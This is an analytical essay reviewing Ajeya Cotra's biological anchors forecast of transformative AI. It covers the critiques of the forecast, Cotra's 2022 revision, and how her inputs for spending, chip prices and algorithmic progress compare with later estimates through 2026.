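In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett argues that the report should barely reduce anyone's uncertainty. This is partly because the compute requirement is so uncertain, but his main complaint is that Cotra used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Her final distribution leaves out the uncertainty in those numbers, and he thinks including it would make the distribution wider still. Before 2020, he thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and after reading the report he still did. He accepts that the report is a useful answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to take centuries.

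Barnett concluded that the corrected forecast should be later as well as wider, because he expected slower progress in hardware. A reader replied in the comments that extra uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, so the widening alone should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

Barnett's objection matters for testing because wide distributions overlap. His range of 10 to 100 years and Cotra's forecast give similar probabilities to most of what could happen by 2040, so hardly any of those events would produce a large likelihood ratio between them. A narrower forecast would be easier to distinguish from Cotra's. Cotra's distribution puts about 5% on a typical order of magnitude of compute, so a rival that put 50% on the correct one would gain a likelihood ratio of ten. Only the arrival of transformative AI would establish which order of magnitude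 was correct, but compute budgets that grew past the rival's range without producing transformative AI would count against it much sooner.

### What could refute a bound?

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms but thinks the report can still be used to limit the range of reasonable dates for transformative AI. The framework treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error, with compute as the only major obstacle. He says developers will almost certainly build it in some other way. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are plainly important, so he doesn't use it to estimate the most likely year.

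| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The figure for 2060 is based on his sense that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. For most subjects he would put this at 60 or 65%, but he lowered it because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. If Cotra's trends hold, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had forty years to work on the problems that compute alone doesn't solve.

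Cotra had described her results similarly in a passage of the report that Karnofsky quotes. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as in 2025, because data, testing or regulation would hold developers back even if they could pay for the compute. She expected it to underestimate the chance for dates as late as 2075, because someone would probably have found a different route by then. She decided to treat the numbers as a rough central estimate.

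A bound in this form is very hard to refute by waiting. Karnofsky gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by the end of 2060. If it doesn't, a sceptic who gave that outcome 90% gains a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 after four decades. The ratio would fall to 1.2 if Karnofsky's probability of arrival were 25%, the lowest he finds reasonable. An early arrival wouldn't refute him either, because he could sympathise with someone who gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2036.

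The reasons for the bound are easier to test than the bound itself. If compute stopped getting cheaper in the 2030s, or larger models stopped getting better, Karnofsky would have much less reason to be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. Yudkowsky disputed that larger models would keep getting better. When OpenPhil suggests in the dialogue that the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit on the compute needed, he replies that the method may not work at all. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's human-sized model and trained with existing methods, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. It might perform as well as GPT-4 would, but not much better.

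That is the kind of near-term claim he had asked Cotra's side for. Karnofsky disagreed with a looser form of it. He thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Nobody has trained the unchanged design at close to the size Cotra had in mind, so Yudkowsky's guess has never been strictly tested. But later models that still use large neural networks and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters, have gone well beyond GPT-4. This favours Karnofsky's view, though developers have also added other forms of training. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that events had borne out most of the assumptions that critics challenged, but it rejected the date in the 2050s.

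Yudkowsky also claims that Cotra's compute requirement is predictably too high. Researchers keep learning and look for methods that need less compute, so the one that finally works should need less than any method known today. For readers who insist on biology, he suggests putting evolution at one end of a scale and a single brain at the other, and watching progress move from the first towards the second. By his estimate, gradient descent had already covered ten orders of magnitude of that distance. OpenPhil objects that an estimate can't be predictably too high if the method behind it might not work at all. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He replies that the biological estimate is little help in predicting dates, and that he has separate reasons for thinking AI will come sooner.

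Karnofsky doubts that a different kind of AI will dominate by 2040, because neural networks have produced most of the breakthroughs of the past decade. That view can be checked in 2040 whether or not transformative AI has arrived. He also says the framework gives no positive argument against someone who expects transformative AI soon for other reasons. His case against early dates depends mainly on the burden of proof, so the framework supports a latest plausible date much better than an earliest one.

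### Is evolution a ceiling?

The framework's confidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2100 relies on the evolution anchor. If Cotra's projected trends hold, a developer could by then afford as much computation as all animal brains in history have performed combined. The argument is that if blind natural selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, engineers should be able to do it too.

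One objection is that evolution required an environment as well as brains. Cotra's formula counts the computation used to run the model but not the computation used to simulate its environment. She defends this for text, images and sound, which take almost no computation to process compared with running a large model. For games, she notes that running the player and running the game take similar amounts of computation. It is less clear that her reasoning holds for an environment rich enough to produce intelligence. Her critics argue that the natural world may be at least as complex as the brains in it.

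A commenter answered that Cotra's figures allow 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second of all the nervous systems alive, so adding 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra compute comes to about 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre, which would give each ten-by-ten-metre patch roughly the power of a high-end graphics card. This might be enough for a detailed physical world. But if each of the 10^21 worms needs its own detailed simulation, each would get only a few thousand FLOP per second. Giving each one even a modest graphics card would raise the compute required by about seven orders of magnitude.

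The commenter thought the worms hardly mattered because Cotra's estimate was already uncertain by about six orders of magnitude in either direction. The critics replied that the compute needed to simulate worlds might not fall as quickly as the compute needed for training, because the measurements of algorithmic progress come from training. There is also a selection effect, since people could only have appeared on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Evolution may therefore have been unusually quick on Earth, and a typical rerun might take longer.

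Both sides agreed that this makes little difference to forecasts for the next few decades, but it matters more for the ceiling. The earlier table's inputs put the evolution anchor's median in 2074. Six more orders of magnitude would move it to the 2120s, because computation stops getting cheaper in the late 2070s and only better algorithms and economic growth continue to close the gap. The anchor would then no longer imply that transformative AI will probably arrive this century.

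Jennifer Lin's objection is more basic, because extra compute doesn't resolve it. Before researchers can imitate evolution, they have to specify a space of possible algorithms containing something that could grow into general intelligence, and a search has to be able to find it in a reasonable time. Evolution searched among organisms, and human beings are proof that its space contained intelligence. Nobody knows how to write down an artificial space with the same property. If researchers choose a space that lacks it, the search will fail however long they run it.

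Cotra's best answer, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, is that she assumed a broad range of unknown routes at each level of difficulty, and that the one she describes is only an illustration. This makes her position more plausible and harder to test. If researchers tried to evolve an intelligent program and failed, she could say that another route of similar difficulty was still open. Smaller experiments would be more informative. For example, researchers could estimate how much computation evolution used to produce an insect and try to evolve comparable behaviour with that amount. Success would show that people can specify a suitable space at least for insects, and repeated failure would support Lin.

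### The olympiad odds

Early in his essay, Yudkowsky recommends that people with conflicting models look for a test for which the models predict different results. He and Christiano tried to find one in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly and Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps, but they struggled to name events in the next few years to which they gave clearly different probabilities. One event they found was an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 8%.

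In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of at least two. If no AI had succeeded, the result would have favoured Christiano's forecast by a ratio of about 1.1.

Neither probability came from Cotra's framework, although Christiano had advised her on it. To derive one from it, he would have needed to know how large a model must be to solve olympiad problems and how long the task's effective horizon is. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, or about 5,400 seconds per problem. With that horizon and the brain-sized model that Cotra assumes for transformative AI, her formula gives 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, which would have put the gold medal in about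 2047. Even with a horizon of one second, the training run would have cost thousands of times more than anyone could afford in 2025. A defender can reply, as with the customer-service calls, that a much smaller model might be enough.

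## What did Cotra change in 2022, and how much of the change came from evidence?

In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She listed seven reasons to expect transformative AI sooner, roughly in order of importance. The first four came from reconsidering what a transformative model must be able to do and how fast investment in AI would grow. Only the last three were facts she had learned since 2020, and two other facts pointed towards later dates.

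The 2020 figures were the model's output, which Cotra says was close to her overall view at the time. The 2022 figures were her personal probabilities, and she expected them to be volatile. She used 2036 as a reference year because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was above 10%.

### What the factor of three measures

Cotra expressed the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio, dividing the new odds by the old:

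(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 / 0.176 = 3.05

The same calculation gives only 1.5 for 2050, so the revision changed the odds of an early arrival more than the odds of arrival by mid-century.

A likelihood ratio normally measures the strength of an observation, but Cotra's figure also includes what she calls "logical updates from thinking more since 2020". Unlike observations, which could have turned out differently, the arguments she noticed in 2022 were equally sound in 2020. If she had noticed them then, she would have started above 15%. The two contributions multiply, so if the observations alone had contributed a ratio of 1.5, the new arguments would have contributed about 2, and only the 1.5 would reflect events in the world.

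### Automating AI research first

The most important reason was that Cotra came to think the first transformative model could be less capable than she had assumed. She had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. AI systems that could do this would speed up AI development, leading to better systems that could automate the rest of science.

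In Cotra's simplified example, human developers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only about one if they suddenly got AI developers that sped up progress tenfold. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI development was especially suited to training on short tasks. Requiring AI to automate only AI development therefore reduced both the model size and the effective horizon in her formula for training compute.

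Much depends on whether automation would speed up progress tenfold. A reader objected that computing power, as well as human labour, limits AI research, since even small experiments have to wait for it. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for computation, doing the other half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster, and Cotra's ten years become five and a half. Another reader doubted that automated tinkering with network designs would lead to automated science, which might require a new kind of learning algorithm.

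A third reader thought the ability to automate AI development sounded like the "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra said she didn't expect anyone to stumble upon. Cotra replied that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and would gradually take over harder ones. She thought this could happen quite fast, but she didn't expect a sudden jump after a period in which little happened.

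Cotra was still forecasting an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, but she had changed her mind about which model would be enough to cause it. This change did not come from new evidence about AI.

### Doing without efficient learning

Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because of meta-learning, which means training a model to learn new skills quickly by itself. The model would have to practise mastering difficult things, such as a video game or a new kind of mathematics, and this had raised her median for the effective horizon to several subjective hours.

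In 2022 Cotra wrote that she had seen little evidence that such training took less computation than she had assumed. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but she didn't count this as the relevant kind of learning. A model already trained on English and French needs only two translated sentences before it translates the next one, and a bilingual person would see what to do just as quickly. She also didn't accept EfficientZero as evidence. That program took about two hours per game to learn how simple video games behave, and she thought a person would need 15 to 60 seconds to see what was going on. A reader replied that the comparison was unfair, because an adult has already spent years watching objects move and collide.

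Cotra described two results that would have changed her mind. One was a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours. The other was a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

The observations therefore fit Cotra's 2020 assumption that training a model to learn efficiently takes a lot of compute. She shortened the horizon anyway because she had decided that the first transformative models could do without efficient learning. Coding models can train on the enormous amount of code that programmers have written, and companies could add their private code and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. A program also shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and experiment that led to it. A model trained on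 all this might be able to speed up AI research without learning any unfamiliar skills. Cotra still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but probably after less efficient coding models had accelerated the field.

In her framework, cutting the effective horizon from three hours to 32 seconds reduces the compute requirement by a factor of about 340. That brings the training run forward by about seven years on her 2020 trends.

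### A language model the size of a brain

Cotra also gave significant weight to "GPT-N", her name for scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain, which would take less compute. The midpoint of her short-horizon anchor, on a logarithmic scale, was about 32 seconds, compared with about one second for a language model. With the model size she assumes for transformative AI, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP at one second, 32 times less than at the midpoint. This brings the date forward by more than four years.

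Cotra meant that developers could train the model to predict text and then train it further by rewarding good behaviour, as long as the further training took far less data than the original training. She had thought of this possibility in 2020, but it became more important once she had lowered the bar for transformative AI and come to think short horizons more plausible.

### Money that follows success

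The fourth reason concerned the economic half of the model. In 2020 Cotra had extended past trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms without much thought about what drove them. In 2022 she preferred a model in which progress depends on investment in research. Forecasters would estimate how much chips and algorithms had improved for each increase in research effort, then forecast future effort and calculate progress from it. If AI products made a lot of money, companies would invest more than the historical trend suggests, and AI systems might also do some of the research.

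This was a better way to forecast the inputs, and Cotra credits the idea to Carl Shulman and the research behind it to Tom Davidson. But it moves the forecast earlier only if AI attracts more investment than the old trend implied. In 2022 she was surprised by how little language models were used commercially, so the evidence at the time only weakly supported this reason.

### What had happened since 2020

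Deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers, continued to improve with scale between 2020 and 2022. Progress could have stalled but did not, and Cotra said this made her modestly more confident that the techniques of 2020 would be enough for transformative AI.

The effect was small because she had started by giving this premise an 80% probability. Two years without a stall could not justify certainty, but even if they had raised that probability to 100%, and nearly all of her 15% for 2036 depended on the premise, the 15% would have risen only to about 19%, a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

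Cotra next pointed to surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had organised a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks, including the scores for 30 June 2022. Two were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two tested computer vision.

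| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was optimistic. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

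Several details weaken the result as evidence. The record on MATH came out on the last day of the forecast period, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss much smaller. The average participant stood to win only about $20 per question, and the website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But weak incentives don't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters, who faced no such limit, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

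In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt checked his own July 2022 forecasts against the 2023 results. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he was no longer underestimating progress by much. A forecaster should update once on the 2022 surprise and not assume similar surprises will come every year.

The likelihood ratio these scores provide for transformative AI by 2036 is hard to estimate because Cotra's framework did not predict them. She was unsure how much to update on them and thought she might have updated too little. A reader pointed out that both record scores came from fairly simple techniques with massive compute, which supports her premise that compute drives progress but doesn't show how much compute transformative AI requires.

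The last of the seven reasons was a correction. Cotra had put the price of computation in 2020 at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she now thought was nearly ten times too low. She had used a chip that was about to be replaced by one two to three times better for the money. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Multiplying the three factors gives

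2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

She did not change her forecast of how fast prices would fall. A price 9.4 times lower brings every training run forward by nearly three years, as long as her trends in spending, prices and algorithms all continue. Her 2020 curve rose from about 11% in 2032 to about 17% in 2036, so moving it three years earlier would add about five percentage points to the probability for 2036. An increase from 15% to 20% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That effect is surprisingly large for the last item on her list, but the lower price is unrelated to brains.

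### Did Chinchilla point to later dates?

Cotra's clearest technical reason for later dates was a 2022 result on how to train language models, known as Chinchilla after the model DeepMind built to test it. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They got the best results for a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and data in the same proportion. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

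In Cotra's formula, the number of training examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. For her model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 examples. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15, if each token counts as an example. Under that rule, the training run needs about nine times as much data and compute as under her formula, which delays it by nearly three years.

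Readers disagreed about whether this was the right conclusion. One argued that the old method of training still worked, so discovering a better one could only bring transformative AI closer. Whether this is correct depends on what the forecaster holds fixed:

- If the forecaster takes the model's size from the brain and assumes that it must have the best amount of data for that size, the requirement rises.
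- If the forecaster fixes a level of performance, a more efficient way to reach it lowers the requirement.

Cotra's method holds model size fixed. Several readers thought this assumption no longer made sense. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have built brains that are too large for the data they receive. An AI developer can add data more easily, so a model much smaller than a brain might match a person. On this argument, Chinchilla is evidence for earlier dates.

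Another objection was that the result might not apply to brains at all. People outperform language models on many tasks after encountering only a few billion words, far fewer than the models train on. Hoffmann and colleagues had measured how one kind of network learns from one kind of text, and a system that learns more like a person could follow a different rule.

A shortage of data could also delay a model of this size. One reader cited an estimate by Nostalgebraist that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available. The rule of thumb requires nearly 2,000 times that much for Cotra's model. Developers could add sound, video and private text, or make up for the missing data with more compute. If these measures were necessary and very expensive, Chinchilla would imply later dates after all.

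The argument about smaller models seems right as a criticism of Cotra's calculation. Finding a way to reach a given ability with less compute shouldn't delay transformative AI unless there is an independent reason for the model to be as large as a brain. The same argument weakens the neural-network anchors, because it implies that a machine with a brain's abilities need not be as large as a brain.

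### Language models without customers

Cotra's other reason for later dates was that companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected. She had expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than Codex, OpenAI's programming model. She thought that either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had expected. A reader suggested that large companies were holding their models back for fear of scandal.

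This reason did not last. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her December 2024 predictions for 2025. They were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

She also still rejected some claims common among people with short timelines. She put only about a 15% chance on a transformative model costing less than $10 billion to train, and about the same chance on a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies training it.

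### How much came from evidence?

Cotra's ranking of her seven reasons for earlier dates puts a rough upper limit on the share of the change that came from evidence. If all seven had been equally important, each would have multiplied the odds by about 1.17, and the three that were observations would together have multiplied them by about 1.6. She ranked those three last, so they should have contributed no more than this. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises a probability of 15% to about 22%, and rethinking accounts for the rest of the rise to 35%. Her reasons for later dates were also observations, and including them makes the net contribution of evidence even smaller.

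Putting the corrections into the 2020 model gives a similar answer. The price correction makes computation 9.4 times cheaper, and Chinchilla, as Cotra interpreted it, makes the neural-network training runs about nine times larger, so the two almost cancel for those anchors. The remaining evidence is the surprising benchmark results and the absence of a stall, partly offset by the lack of commercial use.

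These estimates are rough because Cotra ranked her reasons only approximately and did not give each one a number. If her reading of Chinchilla was wrong, more of the change should be attributed to evidence. But none of the observations tested her estimate of the brain's computing speed or the weights she gave the anchors, so the revision is weak evidence that events between 2020 and 2022 contradicted the framework.

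### The uneven years

Several readers used Cotra's new numbers to calculate the probability of transformative AI arriving in each year. She also mentioned about a 10% chance by 2026, which makes the pattern of yearly probabilities stranger.

| Period | Probability in the period | Average per year | Probability if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 6% |
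| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.75% | 23% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1% | 20% |

The yearly probability halves after 2026, nearly triples after 2030 and drops by almost three quarters after 2040. Readers found the low figure for the late 2020s hard to justify, and one suggested moving the 10% from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

Cotra defended the drop in probability after 2040. She argued that companies could increase their spending on training quickly in 2022 because they were starting from a low level. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars and would find it much harder to keep increasing the amount. The reader who had questioned the drop agreed that spending growth would slow, but said Cotra would have to be very sure that it would slow right around 2040. If she were unsure of the date, the probability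 would decline more gradually.

The numbers also did not account for regulation. A reader noted that governments could control AI through the few expensive factories that make advanced chips. Cotra's 2020 report had explicitly excluded events that might interrupt normal progress. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, a forecast that did not account for it would look badly wrong even if its compute estimates were right.

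### Social pressure

Cotra called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and listed pressures on her judgement in both directions. She had a motive to revise her forecast slowly, because a large revision would make the earlier one look less reasonable. She might also gain the most credit by keeping some hope that her original view was right.

On the other hand, most of Cotra's friends expected transformative AI soon, and she had staked her career on its risks, a decision that shorter timelines made look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though she thought most economists and AI researchers would have called them too early. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been, and had spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow.

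These pressures matter more for rethinking than for observation, because Cotra could choose which assumptions to reconsider but nobody at Open Philanthropy could choose the score on MATH. The four arguments at the top of her list all shortened the forecast. Someone who looks for arguments in only one direction will usually find some, and they can all be sound. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made the related point in 2026 that Cotra had revised about five parts of her model, which shows how many choices the method leaves to the forecaster, even though nobody could show that social pressure had influenced her choices.

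The same model gives very different dates when it uses other forecasters' inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces some of Cotra's economic inputs with those of superforecasters who took part in a tournament on existential risk. The superforecasters expected chip prices to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly than Cotra did, and their median inputs gave a median date of about 2090. Replacing the inputs made the date about forty years later, a change four times as large as Cotra's own revision and in the opposite direction.

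### Her forecasts since then

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* guesses that Cotra's timelines have shortened further since 2022. A forum commenter put them at a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. The commenter calculated those years from Cotra's reply after Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his own dates. She said hers were similar, "maybe a year slower" for the 25th percentile and one to two years slower for the median.

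The dates also refer to a milestone well short of transformative AI. The commenter compared them with Cotra's 2020 model, which gave about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032, and concluded that her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. The true change is smaller, because the easier milestone should come first. One participant in the discussion thought transformative AI would follow about two years later.

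In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that an AI company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by no more than 25%. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human experts and 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people. In 2022 she had given transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, so judging by her later estimates, that figure was probably too high.

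In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. By then she had joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

She has since defined a milestone called parity, the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing all its technical staff than giving up its AI agents. Greenblatt forecasts a similar milestone in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of his post, puts his median at early 2031 and Cotra's date at early 2030. Her date is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the probabilities on her own blog.

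Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten of Cotra's January predictions as of 13 August. For each of five kinds of task, she had chosen one goal that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching during the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. AI systems had already earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but they were nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

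Cotra wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could still begin in 2026. But she did not think the early results should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier than most for AI.

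## How have its forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress turned out?

Cotra's forecast of the raw compute in the largest training run of 2025 was fairly accurate. But algorithms have improved much faster than she expected, and she probably also underestimated how fast spending would grow after 2025. Both mistakes would make her dates too late even if she were right about the compute requirement.

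Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much money and computation go into AI. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch's estimates for 2023. John Crox used later figures in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which evaluates a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extends Cotra's framework to include AI systems that speed up AI research. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander relies on Crox's numbers to review Cotra's forecast, and applies most of Crox's criticisms of Davidson's model to Cotra's as well.

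| Input | Forecast in 2020 | Observed | Source for the observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then growing 1.3 times a year | About $400 million for GPT-4.5; growing about 2.5 times a year | *Takeoff speeds update*, from Epoch's estimates |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, growing 1.3 times a year | More than 3.8 × 10^18 by 2023; growing 1.35 to 1.6 times a year | *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* for the level, *Takeoff speeds update* for the growth |
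| Length of training runs | Not in the model | Perhaps growing 1.3 times a year | Calculated below from Epoch's estimates |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2 to 1.4 times a year | About 3 times a year | *Takeoff speeds update*, from Epoch's estimates |

### Spending

Hadshar quotes Cotra's 2020 guess that some company had already spent between $2 million and $8 million on a training run it had not made public. From that level, spending had to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 every year to reach $1 billion in 2025. By 2022, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely than she had first thought.

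The superforecasters, who made their predictions in 2022, expected far less. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their most aggressive was $70 million. Epoch estimates that actual spending had passed the median by 2023. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, according to an Epoch estimate cited in the discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*. That is 40% of Cotra's forecast, but more than her conservative forecast of $300 million and more than eleven times the superforecasters' median. Cotra's forecast also covered runs that companies keep secret, so the most expensive run could have cost more than GPT-4.5.

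Her forecast for the years after 2025 looks less accurate. She expected the cost of the largest run to double every two and a half years, or grow by 32% a year. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, compute spending is quadrupling every year at the AI developer Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

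These totals include the cost of experiments and serving customers, while Cotra forecast the cost of a single run. A company's total can therefore triple without its largest run growing. In March 2026, after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported new evidence that final training runs account for a minority even of research spending. GPT-4.5's $400 million was about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Cotra had assumed the final run would take about a fifth of a project's budget.

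If Anthropic put 6% of its current annual rate of nearly $40 billion into one run, that run would cost about $2.3 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 2026 on Cotra's trend. On this rough estimate, her forecast was too low, but by much less than the growth in total spending suggests.

### Chip prices and longer runs

In 2020 Cotra forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and in 2022 she corrected this to 3.8 × 10^18. By 2023 Epoch's estimate was already higher than both figures and the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17. The superforecasters' figure was too low partly because their question was about retail prices, and large companies pay less. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Cotra's 2020 forecast will turn out too low by a factor of more than nine on Epoch's measure.

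The cost of an actual training run suggests a smaller error. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Alexander's retrospective, reproduces a machine-written estimate that GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP. At a cost of $400 million, that is at least 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, $400 million would have bought 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the lower bound. Part of the gap may come from networking, idle time and other costs of a real run, which chip prices leave out.

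Cotra's spending and price forecasts, taken together, were close for 2020 to 2025. They imply a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the lower bound for GPT-4.5's training compute is a quarter of that. They also imply that raw compute would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 4.3 a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the observed growth as a factor of 3.6 a year, and Crox gives it as four to five.

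Cotra was also close on how fast computation gets cheaper. She forecast that its price would halve every two and a half years, which means 32% more FLOP per dollar each year. Epoch's website gave 35%, but Crox notes that the result depends on the years measured, and he uses a range of 35 to 60%. Cotra had called her hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical reports nor interviewed any hardware experts.

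According to Epoch's headline figures, spending grew 2.6 times a year and raw compute 4.6 times. If hardware improved by 35% a year, higher spending and better hardware would together explain compute growth of only 2.6 × 1.35 = 3.5 times a year. Training runs that lasted about 30% longer each year could account for the rest, since a developer who runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the compute without buying more chips.

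*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra ignored the length of training runs, but her model mostly covers it under spending. She priced computation at the hourly rent of a chip, so a run that takes twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Length is a separate input only when spending means the cost of buying the chips.

### The algorithmic error

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They studied programs that recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. They took six open-source models dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, and recorded the FLOP this took.

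The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which works out to a halving roughly every 16 months over seven years. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano told Cotra that an older study of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

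Cotra slowed these rates to a halving of compute requirements every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving their scores on narrow benchmarks, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She gave each anchor its own rate because if transformative AI already takes little compute, there is less room to reduce it. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the rate in the other direction.

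Epoch's estimates suggest that algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts at 1.3 times a year. Epoch's December 2022 analysis found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Crox uses Epoch's later figure of about three times a year. At that rate, a developer in 2024 could train a system with about a tenth of the compute that an equally capable one had needed in 2022.

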